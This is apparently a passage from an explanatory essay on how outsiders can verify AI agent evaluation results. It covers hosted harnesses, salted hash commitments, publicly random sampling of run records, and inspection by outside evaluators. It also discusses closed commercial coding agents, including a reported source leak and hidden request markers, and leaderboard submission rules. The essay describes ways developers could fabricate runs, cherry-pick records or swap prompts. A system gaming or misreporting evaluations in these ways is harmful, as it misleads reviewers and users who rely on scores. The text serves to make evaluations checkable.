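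A hosted service keeps the harness on the developer's servers and lets outsiders send it tasks. Reviewers can then test the agent on problems written after the evaluation, which the evaluated model could not have memorised. They can also measure how much its results vary and check edge cases such as the year 1900, but they cannot see why it succeeds. The developer could also change the agent between the evaluation and the review, recognise the reviewers' accounts, keep copies of their tasks, or shut down the service.

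Hosting can work for a hidden grader too. Reviewers could check it by submitting one solution they know is correct and one they know is wrong. Zhong and colleagues ran such controls on five coding tasks, and the first results were wrong because their software had not installed the official tests before applying each solution. After the repair, all five correct solutions passed and all five empty ones failed. A hosted grader needs a submission limit because a developer with unlimited attempts could work out the hidden tests from the verdicts.

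### Committing to a file without showing it

A hash commitment lets a developer withhold a file now and prove later that it has not changed. It uses the same SHA-256 function that identifies a container image, with one addition. For the checker's prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer computes $h$, the SHA-256 digest of the prompt file.
2. A computer generates a random value $s$, called a salt, which the developer keeps secret.
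3. The developer publishes a digest $c$ of both values.
4. Later, a reviewer receives the file and $s$, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published $c$.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses the formula

$$c = \text{SHA-256}(t \,\|\, s \,\|\, h)$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end and $t$ is a fixed tag. The salt is 32 bytes long. A different prompt would give a different digest, so the developer could not pass it off as the original.

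The salt prevents competitors from working out the file's contents by guessing. The checker's prompt may be a single sentence, and a competitor who knows what it does might narrow the wording down to a billion possibilities. Without a salt, the competitor could compute the digest of each one and look for a match, which would take 100 seconds at ten million digests per second. If the secret were only a retry limit in an otherwise public settings file, a few dozen guesses might be enough. With the salt, the competitor would also have to guess which of $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) possible salts was used. The protection ends if the salt leaks, so the developer should give it only to people who also receive the file.

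The check takes seconds. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) prints the digest of its sealed research plan, the file's length of 101,629 bytes, and the commands that recompute both. Three statements in the plan were true when it was sealed but are now false, including the statement that the text has no results. Its authors left all three in place because correcting even one word would have changed the digest.

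Separate commitments let a developer open one file and keep the others closed. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) commits separately to each entry in some of its lists of predictions, using a different salt for each entry. It also timestamps its file of fingerprints in the Bitcoin blockchain, so anyone can check that the file existed on a given date. For an evaluation, that date should fall before the run. A commitment made afterwards shows only that the file has not changed since the commitment, so the developer could have edited the prompt between the run and the commitment.

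A developer could also seal ten versions of a prompt and later open the most convenient one. Publishing the full list of commitments in advance, with a label for each run, prevents this. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* keeps withdrawn lists on record and declares each withdrawal in a later manifest.

None of this shows that the file produced the score. The developer could commit to one prompt and run another, or commit to the real harness and invent the results. *MemStrata* (2026), a study of a memory system for language models, notes that hashes and signatures do not prevent someone from fabricating a run, using known answers, or choosing favourable results outside the harness. Mittal proposes freezing a manifest before each future ChromaFlow run, with hashes of the prompts, policies, scorer and task list. This would expose a later change to any of them, but someone would still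 have to confirm that the run used those files.

### Opening a random sample

Commitments can also cover run records. Suppose the calendar agent's developer cannot publish all 300 records because they would reveal the hidden tests, but could accept revealing about 30. If the developer chose the 30, it might pick the tidiest ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes a way to avoid this. The developer first commits to every record and to the total number, so none can be removed later. It also commits to the chance that each record will be revealed and to a future round of a public random beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The number from that round determines the sample. The developer may reveal extra records, but must label them as voluntary.

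Suppose each record has a 10% chance of selection and the developer has falsified 15 of the 300. The chance that at least one false record lands in the sample is

$$1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 79\%$$

With only three false records, the chance falls to about 27%. The method is therefore good at exposing widespread falsification but poor at finding a few altered results. It also helps only if reviewers can recognise a false record, and an invented transcript can look plausible. The sampled tasks become public too, so the benchmark's maintainers may have to replace them.

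### Inspection by an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator with access to everything can connect the committed files to the score. For the calendar agent, the evaluator would first check each file against its published digest, then do a replay. If the harness's requests match those in the run records, the committed harness is consistent with the records. The evaluator can then search the checker's prompt for leaked tests, regrade the saved files, and run the agent afresh on some of the tasks. The fresh run matters because a developer who invented the model replies could have used them to produce matching requests.

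The public receives the inspector's report instead of the files. Readers need to know what the inspector saw, which checks failed, who chose and paid the inspector, and whether the developer could edit the report. They still have to trust the inspector's skill and independence, but no longer have to rely only on the developer, who benefits from a high score.

Software could make inspections easier to verify. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for agent evaluations. Its current reports are unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Planned additions include a digital signature on the report and hashes of the evaluation manifest, the agent's version and the model identifiers. A signature identifies who vouches for a report and makes later edits detectable. But a developer's signature proves only that the developer made the claim, so a signature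 from whoever ran or observed the evaluation is stronger evidence.

Plans for the protocol also include a sealed mode, in which the software can check an agent's answers against commitments that the development team cannot read. Answers such as "yes" or "1900" are even easier to guess than a short prompt, so each would need a secret salt. Another planned feature would redact regulated personal data before an outside evaluator receives the records. A hospital, for example, could then show an inspector what the agent did without naming the patient.

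### Commercial agents

Vendors of coding agents differ in how much of the harness they publish. An evaluator who uses OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI can cite a commit for the system prompt, because both have public repositories. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as compressed code that is hard to read, so an evaluator can usually cite only a version number.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source of Claude Code version 2.1.88 by releasing it with a source map, a debugging file that connects compressed code to the original. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that the file exposed 1,906 proprietary files, and that an early version had leaked in the same way in February 2025. Developers copied the code, about 512,000 lines, across GitHub within hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained*. Anthropic blamed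 a packaging issue caused by human error and said that no customer data or credentials were exposed, as the newsletter *Anthropic Goes Open Source* reports. Despite the newsletter's title, this was not an open-source release.

The leak gives evaluators little to build on. It did not come with permission to republish the files, and unofficial copies may disappear or contain changes. The code also describes a single version, with 44 feature flags for capabilities at various stages of readiness, so two people with that version might get different behaviour if their flags differed.

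Release notes can be incomplete too. *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (Clubic, July 2026) reported a researcher's discovery that Claude Code had been adding invisible characters to some requests since April. The markers targeted users who connected through proxies in China or through competing AI laboratories, and no release note mentioned them. Nothing in the report suggests that they affected benchmark scores, but they were part of the text the harness sent, and a reader with only the version number and the release notes would not have known about them.

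An evaluator of a closed product can still record the exact package and its digest, which identify the software better than a version number. Switching off automatic updates keeps the software the same for every task. If the vendor's terms allow it, the evaluator can also capture the product's requests. The release should include these as exact bytes, because a screenshot or printed transcript would not show invisible characters. The captured requests do not show the rules that produced them or anything the vendor adds on its own servers.

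### What a leaderboard could require

A leaderboard's submission rules can determine which of these forms developers use. Requiring open code would let others rerun every entry, but it would exclude closed products that many people use and want to compare. Requiring run records would admit those products and still let outsiders look for cheating, as readers did with IQuestLab's records. This rule works less well for a private test, because the records would reveal the tasks.

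The maintainers of a private test could ask developers to submit their agent in a sealed container, which the maintainers would then run. The maintainers would know which software produced the score, and the developers would not see the tasks. If the agent used a hosted model, the container would need network access, and the maintainers would have to restrict its connections so that it could not send the tasks elsewhere. The model's provider would still receive the tasks.

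A leaderboard could accept all of these entries and group them by whether outsiders can rerun the agent, read its run records, or see only a score that the maintainers measured. Closed and open products could then appear on the same leaderboard without readers assuming they can check both equally well.
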